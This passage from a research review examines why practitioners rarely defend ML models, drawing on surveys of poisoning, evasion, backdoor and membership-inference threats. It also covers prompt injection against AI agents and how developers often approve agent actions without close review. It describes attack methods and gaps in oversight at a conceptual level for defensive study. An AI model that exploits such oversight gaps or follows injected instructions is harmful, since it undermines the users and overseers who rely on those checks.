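Kakkad and colleagues ran a small exercise that shows how widely attitudes and skills can differ. They gave 15 students, most of them specializing in information security, two "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles solved by exploiting or manipulating a system to reveal a hidden code. In the first, the students fed example sentences to a model until it became confident in its classifications, and 12 of them succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot by sending it misleading messages that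 it would learn from, and none succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed. Afterwards, more of the students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, but the exercise gave no sign that they could now test a system for poisoning.

The most direct tests of whether knowledge changes behavior come from experiments on ordinary software. Boenisch and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and colleagues in which computer science students who knew about security practices did not necessarily write secure code. The students used security measures much more only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. In a study of Python developers by Acar and colleagues, each additional year of experience made a secure solution about 5% more likely. If the same holds for protecting models against attacks, knowledge helps somewhat, and it helps most when somebody has asked for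 security.

Practitioners may also lack knowledge partly because they have not needed it. One respondent to the 2020 survey had not yet worked with sensitive data, "so I didn't yet have to build that knowledge". *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, found that the number of defenses depended on whether an organization had met threats or expected to become a target. If people learn about attacks once their work requires it, a survey will find that those who defend their systems know more, even where they gained that knowledge after the need arose. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments, so even in the larger field of responsible AI there is little direct evidence that training changes what practitioners do.

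There is good evidence that practitioners lack knowledge, but not that this is their main obstacle. Training could still remove it, even where others remain.

### Single models and whole workflows

Bieringer and colleagues' second main finding is harder to describe as a lack of knowledge. Academic papers on attacks usually study one model in isolation, but the practitioners also talked about what surrounded the model. Eleven of the 15 described their project as a flow, from collecting data to using the results. Six explained that they had several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within one pipeline, and one of them said that "the models are chained one after the other". Five described the model as part of a larger system.

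Their drawings show what this way of thinking can reveal. A practitioner in business intelligence drew his whole system and, after the interviewers described some attacks, marked in different colors where each could enter. He said a competitor could spoil the labeled training data and a customer could "ask a lot of questions to the API", the interface through which other software queries the model. Another participant drew an attack as three successive red arrows to show how malicious data would travel from component to component. A third, who worked on video surveillance, described a connection that only let data out of the customer's site, so that nothing on the internet could connect to the server there. Someone who looked only at the video model's accuracy would not have thought of this defense.

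There is some evidence that looking at the whole system makes people vague. When asked to specify a threat, one participant replied, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats." Another said the countermeasures were "all in the API" but had to check the documentation before he could explain them. He had drawn his workflow without any threats and admitted that his team did not really protect the machine learning part. These two participants would have trouble producing a useful threat model.

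But the trouble seems to come from a lack of detail rather than from thinking in workflows. Five participants described their projects in great detail, one of them almost line by line, and they too presented them as workflows. A description can follow the data through a whole system and be precise about what happens at each step, as a data flow diagram does.

The workflow view is clearly better for some attacks, such as prompt injection against the email assistant described earlier, where the harm depends mostly on what the assistant has permission to do. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to design the whole system to limit the damage. For responsible AI, Deng and colleagues similarly want researchers to develop measures that fit into a company's whole workflow instead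 of isolated tools that mainly check a model's outputs.

But the workflow view is incomplete. An engineer can draw every data store and connection correctly and still treat the model as a box that turns inputs into answers. The diagram would not show that the model might contain a backdoor, or that its answers might reveal who was in the training data. Researchers have learned about these risks by studying models in isolation. Practitioners who already think in workflows could use this research by drawing the system as they do now and then going through the known attacks at each point where a model appears.

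## The view that organizations give practitioners no reason to act

According to the organizational explanation, practitioners leave models undefended mainly because their employers and clients reward other work. Even an engineer who can identify every point where an attack could enter a system needs paid time to address those weaknesses. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this explanation in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, although their interviews also contain plenty of evidence that practitioners lack knowledge.

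### Interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. Applicants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models, or gathering data for them, at a company. The job offer did not mention security or privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about them. The researchers invited 23 people and dropped two who lacked the required experience.

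The remaining 21 lived on five continents and did fairly ordinary work, such as forecasting sales, valuing property and transcribing calls. Fewer of them had PhDs than in the study of start-up engineers by Bieringer and colleagues. The interviewers asked participants about their education and how they learned new things, then about their team and current project, then about security in general. They asked about attacks on models last, and asked what each participant knew before giving a definition.

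Slightly more than half of the participants had heard of adversarial machine learning, but only one participant had implemented a defense against it. This is evidence against the explanation that practitioners don't act because they lack knowledge, but most participants misunderstood at least one of the concepts involved, which weakens that evidence.

The sample may exaggerate the organizational barriers. Freelancers often work to a delivery date and may rarely meet a client's security staff. The researchers also heard only from practitioners, who may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit they don't know how a defense works.

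### Three barriers

Mink and colleagues identify three barriers: practitioners have little reason to learn about attacks and little good material to learn from, they cannot assess the risk to their own systems, and their companies' structure and goals discourage defenses.

Participants said the field changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so they learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required. The compliance courses covered passwords and phishing. Only one participant, who did data science for a defense intelligence agency, recalled an assigned task that explicitly included attacks on models. Those who wanted to learn on their own had to rely mostly on research papers. The same participant thought perhaps one practitioner in ten could read them.

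One data scientist, who built a tool for summarizing clients' contracts, had never heard that a model could have security problems of its own. The team trained on the client's data without doing much work on it first, so anyone able to add documents to the client's files might have been able to poison the model. Neither the client nor the employer had given the team a reason to check.

Almost all participants had difficulty assessing risk. Only one had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. One data scientist did promise colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input they liked. This is a good way to find crashes and silly answers, but it would probably miss adversarial examples, which attackers usually find by having a computer search through many small changes to an input.

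Another engineer had taken security courses "to convince the big clients" that the company took data privacy seriously. The company let clients query its models over the internet. The engineer had heard of adversarial examples but didn't consider them much of a problem, thinking that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. But anyone allowed to query the models could have tried to make one. The courses the engineer took to satisfy clients had not covered the material that would have corrected this mistake.

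Company structure and goals hindered even people who took security seriously. A data science manager in banking described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it, but relied on it as the first line of defense. Clients could query the bank's models, which is all the access that membership inference requires. Guarding the network does not prevent this attack, but the people who could change the model believed that the security team was handling it. Many companies never decide whose job this is, as a later section discusses. Another participant said that projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses".

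Teams still work separately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists organizational and skill gaps among the most frequently reported problems in monitoring models. These include fragmented ownership, siloed expertise and unclear accountability.

### What a defense costs the people who build it

Some defenses make a model less accurate, including differential privacy, the noise-adding method that hinders membership inference. At each step of training, the software limits how much any single record can change the model and then adds noise, which also obscures real patterns, especially those that appear in only a few records. One analyst interviewed by Mink and colleagues said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff, not the modelers, would have to adapt. Another participant thought customers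 would accept a drop in accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. About two thirds of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance.

A defense can be worthwhile for a company but not for the engineer who would build it. Suppose a defense reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 1%. It saves the company an expected 0.04 × $2 million, or $80,000 a year. If it costs $30,000 a year in staff time and lost accuracy, the company should adopt it. But the engineer who proposes it may miss a delivery date and will have to report a lower accuracy score, and nobody will get credit for the attacks it prevents.

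The company also doesn't know those percentages, because nobody has tested the model. If the defense reduced the chance of a loss only from 1.5% to 1%, it would be worth $10,000 a year, and leaving it out would be the right decision for the company too. A manager who hasn't measured the risk can't tell these two cases apart. The cost is easy to see in both, so the manager tends to decide based on that.

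Other defenses don't reduce accuracy but require people's attention. One is human approval, which Microsoft recommends for risky actions. For example, an AI coding agent can wait for the developer's approval before it runs a command, reads a file or connects to an outside service. Approval matters because an action caused by prompt injection may leave no trace in the finished code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of such agents in August and September 2026. Of the developers, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code and tracking changes across files, as very or extremely mentally demanding. Many avoided some of this effort, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet and outside services (36%), which a hijacked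 agent would use to send out stolen data. Agents still reduced the workload of 83% of the developers, so close review uses up part of a gain. But a developer whose employer counts finished tasks has a strong reason to keep the whole gain by approving actions without close review.

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with lightweight monitoring, since watching a model from outside hardly affects its answers. But practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 people, pointed out that somebody has to learn the monitoring tools, connect them to the system, configure them and keep them running.

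Research on responsible AI suggests that people do more of this work when it counts toward their own evaluation. Deng and colleagues found that developers used to document their models and data informally and on their own initiative. Some companies have since made documentation a measure of employees' performance, and those employees have kept doing it although it is laborious. In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues had left responsible AI work that lacked time and staff for better-supported projects.

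### Whether employers choose the ignorance

The knowledge and organizational explanations are hard to separate because either problem can cause the other. Employers decide what their staff learn at work. The companies in the study by Mink and colleagues paid for phishing training and conferences, but not for training on attacks against models. One engineer, asked whether the company's lunchtime talks had ever covered security, answered "No." In cases like this, a survey will find that practitioners lack knowledge, but they lack it because their employers did not want to pay for the training.

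Ignorance can also explain the missing incentive. Several participants thought that the clients and managers who set a project's requirements had probably never heard of these attacks. If so, they never considered whether to require defenses, and educating one manager might do more than training many engineers.

Of the 161 studies on responsible AI that Deng and colleagues examined, more than 120 found missing expertise, and more than 120 found that companies gave the work lower priority than other AI development. At least 81 studies must therefore have reported both problems.

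An experiment could test whether lack of knowledge or lack of incentive is the main obstacle. Suppose a company trains its engineers thoroughly in attacks on models but leaves deadlines, budgets and performance reviews as they were. If the main obstacle is knowledge, the engineers should start testing their models and adding defenses, and should still be doing so a year later. If it is incentives, they should score better on a quiz about attacks and worry more about them, but their products should change little. Even then, they might adopt defenses that take almost no time or money, such as deleting sensitive fields that the model doesn't need, so the clearest evidence would be whether they adopt defenses that take a lot of either.

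### The nearest tests

No published study seems to have run this experiment on machine learning teams. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) did almost the reverse with ordinary software, giving everyone the same information and changing only the reward. The participants were 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt, none with formal security education, who worked in 14 teams in 2025 to build multiplayer Android games. All the teams received reports from automatic scanners listing security problems in their code. Eight teams could earn bonus points, enough to raise a final mark by a full grade, for having fewer of these problems per line of code. The other six could earn the same number of points for general code quality.

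The teams rewarded for security had a median of about 5 issues per 100 lines, compared with 8 for the others, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The researchers deny that the security teams had a lower rate because they wrote more code, but their regression implies that by the end of the course these teams, which had more members, had written about 50% more server code and 80% more app code than the others. If the extra code contained few problems, the rate per line would have fallen even if nobody had fixed anything. The researchers also assigned rewards by whole class section, so differences between instructors may have contributed to the result.

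The experiment is still modest evidence that people who already have the information use it more when someone rewards them for doing so. It fits the older experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which an explicit request had a similar effect on students. But a scanner report also gives students knowledge by showing them where the problem is, and few practitioners have anything similar for their models.

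The survey of coding agent users also casts doubt on the knowledge explanation. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since developers who approve actions without close review may run into more incidents. But if awareness were enough to make people careful, the developers who knew of incidents or worrying practices should have been less likely to skip close review.

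People whose job is to attack AI systems provide stronger evidence, because they already know how to do it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI, which included looking for harmful content as well as security flaws. Red teaming often began only after developers had finished the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes and a late launch. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defending team win. Another participant's team got into the backend of a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. The defending team could not fix the flaw, and the participant recalled that furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

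In that case, people in the organization found the flaw, so more training for them would have changed nothing. The study cannot show how often this happens, because it had so few interviews, mostly with people who had been red teaming for less than a year. It does show that knowing about a flaw does not always lead to a defense.

### Regulation and customer demands

If incentives matter, pressure from outside the company should change what people do. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, arguing that the company cannot operate in a regulated market without it. They found that this works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

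Customers can have a similar effect when they ask for something specific. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which companies took work on explaining their models' decisions more seriously once practitioners could show that customers wanted it. General interest may have less effect: one participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study, said that customers had become more interested in security but that the company's model and security systems had not changed. A customer who only asks whether a product is secure will probably accept "yes", whereas a customer who requires the results of a poisoning test before buying gives the engineer a reason to run it.

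Regulation has a similar weakness, because companies tend to do little more than what the regulator checks. An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out and more safety would make the product worse for customers. Another participant wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive keywords on an official list, a test the chatbot could pass while still obeying an instruction hidden in a document.

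## The view that academic research studies the wrong attacks

The third explanation is that nobody would bother to carry out many of the attacks researchers study, because they require more access, skill or patience than real attackers have, or achieve something an attacker could get more easily another way. An engineer who ignores such an attack has made the right decision, even if by accident, whereas neglect is a failing under the first two explanations.

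### Which attacks practitioners feared in 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each of their 28 organizations which attack would affect it most.

| Attack | Organizations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The votes add up to 29, although each organization had only one vote. The researchers may have counted one organization twice, as they did in their table of organization types, but one extra vote makes little difference to the results.

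Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. A financial technology company that used machine learning to suggest products to customers said it worried about a similar attack.

Researchers, by contrast, had written a great deal about adversarial examples, the attack at the bottom of the table. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, describe a large body of work on them, the vast majority of it about neural networks studied in isolation. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put the number of articles on AI security at several thousand, and for this figure they cite a list of papers on adversarial examples.

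The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that the practitioners were right. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most harm, not which was most likely. Ten of the organizations were cybersecurity companies, whose products attackers try to evade every day, yet at most two of the ten chose adversarial examples. The others may have thought their detectors could cope, or they may not have recognized the academic name for a familiar problem, such as a spammer rewording a message until it passes the filter.

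### Do attackers compute gradients?

Researchers usually find adversarial examples by computing a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. They then make the changes that move the output furthest toward the result they want. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's internal parameters, which companies rarely publish.

At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that included staff from Meta and Norton, followed this up with three industry cases in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023).

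In the first, a cybersecurity company gave the researchers data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fake websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades, with no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

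This case is better evidence that simple tricks work than that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The researchers saw only pages that had left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page well past the detector's threshold, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the researchers would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it.

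The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of variations to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also combines the layers' results and responds with a delay, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered a block, or even that a model was involved. An attack that fools the deep learning model in a laboratory would also have to get past these other defenses.

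The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution. The third-place team needed 608 but was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, which would make the winners' attack the better one, but a criminal who cares more about time might prefer the third-place team's.

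Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 about adversarial machine learning, 78 covered only deep learning, although industry also uses simpler models. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. Basic terms also varied between papers, so that a "white-box" attacker knew the training data in one paper but not in another.

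The researchers recommend that threat models describe the whole system, not just the model, and include the costs of both attack and defense, counting people's time. They want companies to cooperate more with researchers, for example through bug bounties. They also want researchers to publish their code, which only half of the papers did. They see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

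Researchers still make this argument, but the evidence for it has not grown much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, citing Apruzzese. It adds reasons specific to the field: outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, companies don't design these detectors for outsiders to query, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

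### The access that attackers have

Grosse and colleagues tested researchers' assumptions more directly, by asking practitioners what outsiders could access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI models or data filled in at least part of an anonymous questionnaire about one of their projects. About half had models in production. The team compared the answers with published surveys of the literature on six attacks, including attribute inference, in which an attacker uses the model's parameters to work out a sensitive attribute of the training data.

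| Attack | What research usually assumes | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers; the other 3 assume more) | 6.6% let outsiders reach the training data; 30.3% took none of it from public sources, and 20.4% took less than 10% |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) or less (12), and often also submits an input with the trigger | 4.7% let outsiders do both |
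| Evasion | The attacker knows the model (white-box) or can send it queries (black-box), most often 100 to 1,000 (8 of 11 black-box papers) | 4.1% met the white-box conditions and 34.6% the black-box ones; 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000 queries |
| Model stealing | The attacker can send 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% let outsiders send queries and see the answers; 12.2% set a limit in that range |
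| Membership inference | The attacker can usually make one query about each record and see the answer | 37.3% allowed this |
| Attribute inference | The attacker has the model's parameters | 4.8% allowed this |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The two most common arrangements were to let outsiders send queries and see the answers (32.8%) and to give them no access (25.1%).

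The number of queries assumed in black-box evasion research strongly affects how many systems an attack can work on. An attack that needs 1,000 queries can work only on systems that allow at least that many. In the survey, 7.4% allowed between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, 1.1% allowed more than 100,000, and 15.6% set no limit, for a total of 24.1%. Reducing the attack to 100 queries would add the 4.8% that allowed between 100 and 1,000, for a total of 28.9% (the paper gives 28.8%). Reducing it below 100 could add up to 15.5% more, for a total of up to 44.4%. This second reduction removes fewer than 100 queries, compared with 900 for the first, but may add about three times as many systems. This supports the advice from Grosse and colleagues that researchers should aim for attacks with fewer than 100 queries.

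The same sum shows that the mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table. Most black-box evasion papers assume 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries can also run on a system that allows 5,000 or sets no limit. About 24% to 29% of the systems in the survey therefore allowed enough queries for the typical attack in the literature, five or six times the 4.8% in the matching row. Having enough queries doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds.

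The mismatch for poisoning is also uncertain. The researchers used the share of training data from public sources to estimate how much an attacker could alter, and found that the range most papers study, 10% to 30%, was the least common in practice. But their questionnaire offered "10%-15%" and then "25%-50%", so a practitioner with 20% public data had no correct answer. The share is also only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter through public sources, because no single attacker controls every website a company collects data from. This strengthens the researchers' case, since it makes altering 20% of the data even less likely.

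Other features of the survey probably lead it to understate the danger. Participants could describe access as open to third parties, under access control or closed, and only the first counted as exposure. Paying clients usually have controlled access, so the bank in the study by Mink and colleagues, whose clients could query its models, might not have counted as exposed. A dishonest client could still have tried membership inference. Grosse and colleagues also caution that practitioners can report only the channels they know about.

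The survey gives some support to practitioners who don't worry about these attacks. A quarter of the systems gave outsiders no direct access, which rules out most of the attacks unless the attacker breaks in or tampers with data or models the company takes from elsewhere. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why earlier surveys found only low to medium concern. But they found no significant correlation between people's experience in AI security and how much access their systems gave. Access probably depends on what the product is for. A factory's internal forecasting model, for example, is hard for outsiders to attack because only the factory uses it, whether or not its engineers have heard of evasion. Ignoring the attacks does no harm in that case, but that doesn't mean the engineers have assessed the risk, and they would be unprepared if the company later sold access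 to the model.

### When a defense costs more than the attack

An attack may not be worth defending against even if it is possible. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot reliably force into a chosen behavior. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

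They calculate how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up for robustness. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. The attacks then lower its accuracy by 0.95 percentage points (95% of 1%), to 94.05%. A robust model avoids that loss but makes more mistakes on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. The extra cost of training would raise that threshold.

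The result depends heavily on assuming that all mistakes cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same equation a robust model is the better choice even if its accuracy is only about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. So whether companies are right to neglect attacks depends on how common the attacks are and what they cost, and few companies have measured either. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand, which would at least give an upper bound on the share that are attacks.

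They also rate the main attacks for an average company. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They think model stealing and inversion can be solved with existing tools such as differential privacy, and that poisoning is unrealistic. Attacks that require full knowledge of the model are impractical in their view, because anyone with that much access could do more damage in easier ways. These ratings are their judgments, informed by the literature and their experience in industry.

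The ratings nearly reverse the practitioners' ranking from 2020, in which poisoning came first and adversarial examples last. If Raff and colleagues are right, practitioners were worried about the wrong attack, and academics were right to concentrate on evasion, though they often assumed the attacker knew more than is realistic.

The disagreement is partly over what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their case studies because people had misled it by hand rather than with an algorithm. The financial technology company feared that kind of attack. A company that trains a model on what the public types into it has good reason to worry about poisoning, even if the algorithms in academic poisoning papers would never work against it.

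### Defenses for AI agents

With AI agents, the dispute has shifted from attacks to defenses. Researchers and companies both worry about prompt injection but prefer different ways of limiting it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026).

They collected 59 academic papers from 2022 to April 2026, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security plugins. For the products, they relied on public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports. They counted only defenses in which a person takes some part, even if only by stating the task. Two researchers independently labeled a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on five categories. One then labeled the rest, and the other checked some of the results.

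| Defense | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user limits which files, networks or services the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The user approves or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labeling | Someone marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the marks limit what the agent does with them | 8 | 0 |
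| Intent anchoring | The system checks each action against the user's original request, usually with another language model | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues found no industry use of two defenses that researchers study. They describe these as the two most studied defenses, but their own counts don't support that. Policy specification had the most papers, and two thirds of the products use it. Intent anchoring, one of the two unused defenses, had no more papers than runtime approval. The three defenses in common use account for 22 of the 35 entries in their count of papers.

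Differences in how policies are specified are better evidence of a mismatch. Several products let users write rules in plain English and rely on the agent's own model to follow them, but an injected instruction may override those rules. None of the 13 papers proposed this approach. Researchers mostly designed special rule languages for developers or administrators, with separate software to enforce the rules. These designs are safer, but few ordinary users could write the rules.

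The zeros also cover only the 21 products. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Google announced safeguards for an agent built into its browser, including a "user alignment critic", a separate model that vets the agent's actions without access to untrusted web content. This looks very much like intent anchoring. Google Cloud describes the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that Wang and colleagues list among the papers on trust labeling. The CaMeL paper also dates from 2025, so a research idea can influence a product within months. Many of the other papers are just as recent, and a count from April 2026 cannot show that companies considered and rejected their ideas.

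Wang and colleagues infer from the popularity of human approval that companies have learned from experience what works. That may be partly true, but companies may also favor approval because it is easy to build and leaves the decision, and perhaps the blame, with the user. Its popularity doesn't show that it works well. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that many developers approve actions without close review, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the current methods of human involvement broken.

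### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers have a good reply to the charge that their attackers are unrealistic. A defense has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones, and an attacker with full knowledge tests it harder than today's criminals do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows what can happen without such tests. The paper examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Some made the gradient useless to an attacker, so the standard attacks failed and the models appeared robust. But the adversarial examples still existed, and the paper broke seven of the nine defenses by using better ways to find them.

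*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that a real attacker might not compute gradients. It assumes that such an attacker would instead try random changes and keep the best, which could lead to the same weak points with more effort. If so, a company can use a gradient attack to quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

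This reply conflicts with Apruzzese and colleagues' recommendation to value defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Which position is better depends on how quickly attackers adapt. If a company retrains its spam filter every week, a defense needs to last only a week, and a cheap one may be enough. A model inside a car or an antivirus program stays in use much longer, and attackers can take the product apart to learn how it works. Raff and colleagues are generally skeptical of robust models but accept that such models can be worthwhile for products like these.

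Attacks are also getting cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that a criminal's main expense was the engineering needed to turn the optimization into a tool, rather than the optimization itself. That was reasonable in 2022, but language models can now do much of this engineering. A company that dismissed an attack then because of its cost should estimate that cost again.

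Grosse and colleagues also reject the idea that the research is irrelevant. They found that "all existing threat models are indeed applicable", meaning that for each of the six attacks, some practitioners gave outsiders the necessary access. The finding doesn't show that the attacks would have succeeded, or that anyone had a reason to try them. But it does mean that a company has to check its own system before dismissing any of these attacks as academic.

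Some of the sharpest criticism comes from researchers who study attacks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of robustness research made little measurable progress because researchers pursued good scores and neglected rigorous testing, and that research on language models risks repeating this. They want harder tests, which is almost the opposite of asking for weaker attackers. Carlini, who is known for breaking defenses, urged the field in the talk *Attacks That Matter* (2021) to look for assumptions that are true in practice but that few people have studied. Carlini also valued research for what it teaches, whether or not a defense proves robust. By that standard, an unrealistic attack can be worth publishing, though an engineer may still be right to leave it out of a threat model.

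### How to tell whether an assumption is unrealistic

A lack of known incidents does not show that an assumption is unrealistic, since companies may not notice or report attacks. A low percentage in a survey does not show this either. Only 4.1% of the systems in the study by Grosse and colleagues met the conditions for white-box evasion, but attackers may concentrate on those systems if they screen passengers or approve large payments.

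A better argument is that attackers have easier ways to get the same result. Researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can make a model wrongly classify it as showing cancer. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who can secretly alter scans in a hospital's system could just as well alter the patient's record. Anyone who thinks the attack matters would have to describe an attacker who can access the scans but not the records.

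An attack also matters less if success would give the attacker nothing useful. Researchers once copied a commercial translation model by sending it sentences and training their own model on its translations, but for only one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues estimate that a thief who wanted the whole product, with over 100 languages, would have to repeat the work more than 5,000 times and might as well build a translation service from scratch. The need for all that repetition doesn't protect a company whose product handles one pair of languages very well.

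The most direct way to test an assumption's effect is to remove it and run the attack again. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which evasion always succeeded when the attacker knew everything about the model, but succeeded at most a third of the time under realistic conditions with imperfect knowledge. For those models, much of the danger came from assuming complete knowledge. How serious a one-third success rate is depends on whether the attacker can easily try again or would be arrested after the first failure. The malware researchers could test their assumption in the same way, by replacing the gradient with random changes and measuring how much longer the attack takes.

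## How often machine learning systems are attacked in practice

Few attacks by criminals on machine learning systems have been documented, even in 2026. The true number could be much higher, because many organizations do not watch their models closely enough to notice an attack. If attacks are rare, practitioners who put other work first may be acting sensibly, regardless of what they know or what their employers reward.

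### A survey of 139 practitioners

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues describe *Machine Learning Security in Industry* as the first estimate of machine learning attacks that never made the news. One of the 139 participants mentioned Log4j, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, so the survey responses probably date from around the start of 2022, when few companies had a language model in a product.

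The researchers recruited unpaid participants, first through their own contacts and then through direct messages to members of online communities for practitioners. One of the communities was for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks, and nine people declined to take part because they knew too little, had not encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people interested in attacks, which would raise the share who report one. Other features of the sample would lower that share. As many as 35 participants were academics without industry experience, and only about 50 participants said their organization had models in production, while models that have not been deployed give attackers little to attack.

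The 32-question questionnaire began with an open question about the most pressing security challenges, before any mention of particular attacks. Participants then said whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, described the most severe one, estimated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months and ticked the security measures their organization used. Next they read short descriptions, with the names left out, of five attacks (poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing) and explained how relevant each was to their work. The remaining questions covered their organization and background.

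The study included a sixth threat that the researchers had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. High ratings for it would have shown that participants were calling everything relevant. They rated it significantly lower than each real attack, although some still expressed high concern. The ratings therefore reflect more than general unease, but they do include some.

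### What participants had experienced

Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) had experienced a circumvention. Only five of them described an attack on a model.

| What they described | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a model | 5 | Evasion (3), poisoning (2) |
| Data breach | 6 | Someone acquiring training data |
| Ordinary security problem | 4 | Theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, botnet traffic |
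| Unclear | 9 | "brute force attacks", or no details |

Three of the five reports are doubtful. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third, a report of poisoning, gave little detail beyond the claim that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other two cases are fairly clear. In one, users spammed a system to improve their chances in a job search. In the other, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data. Neither case required knowing how to compute an adversarial example.

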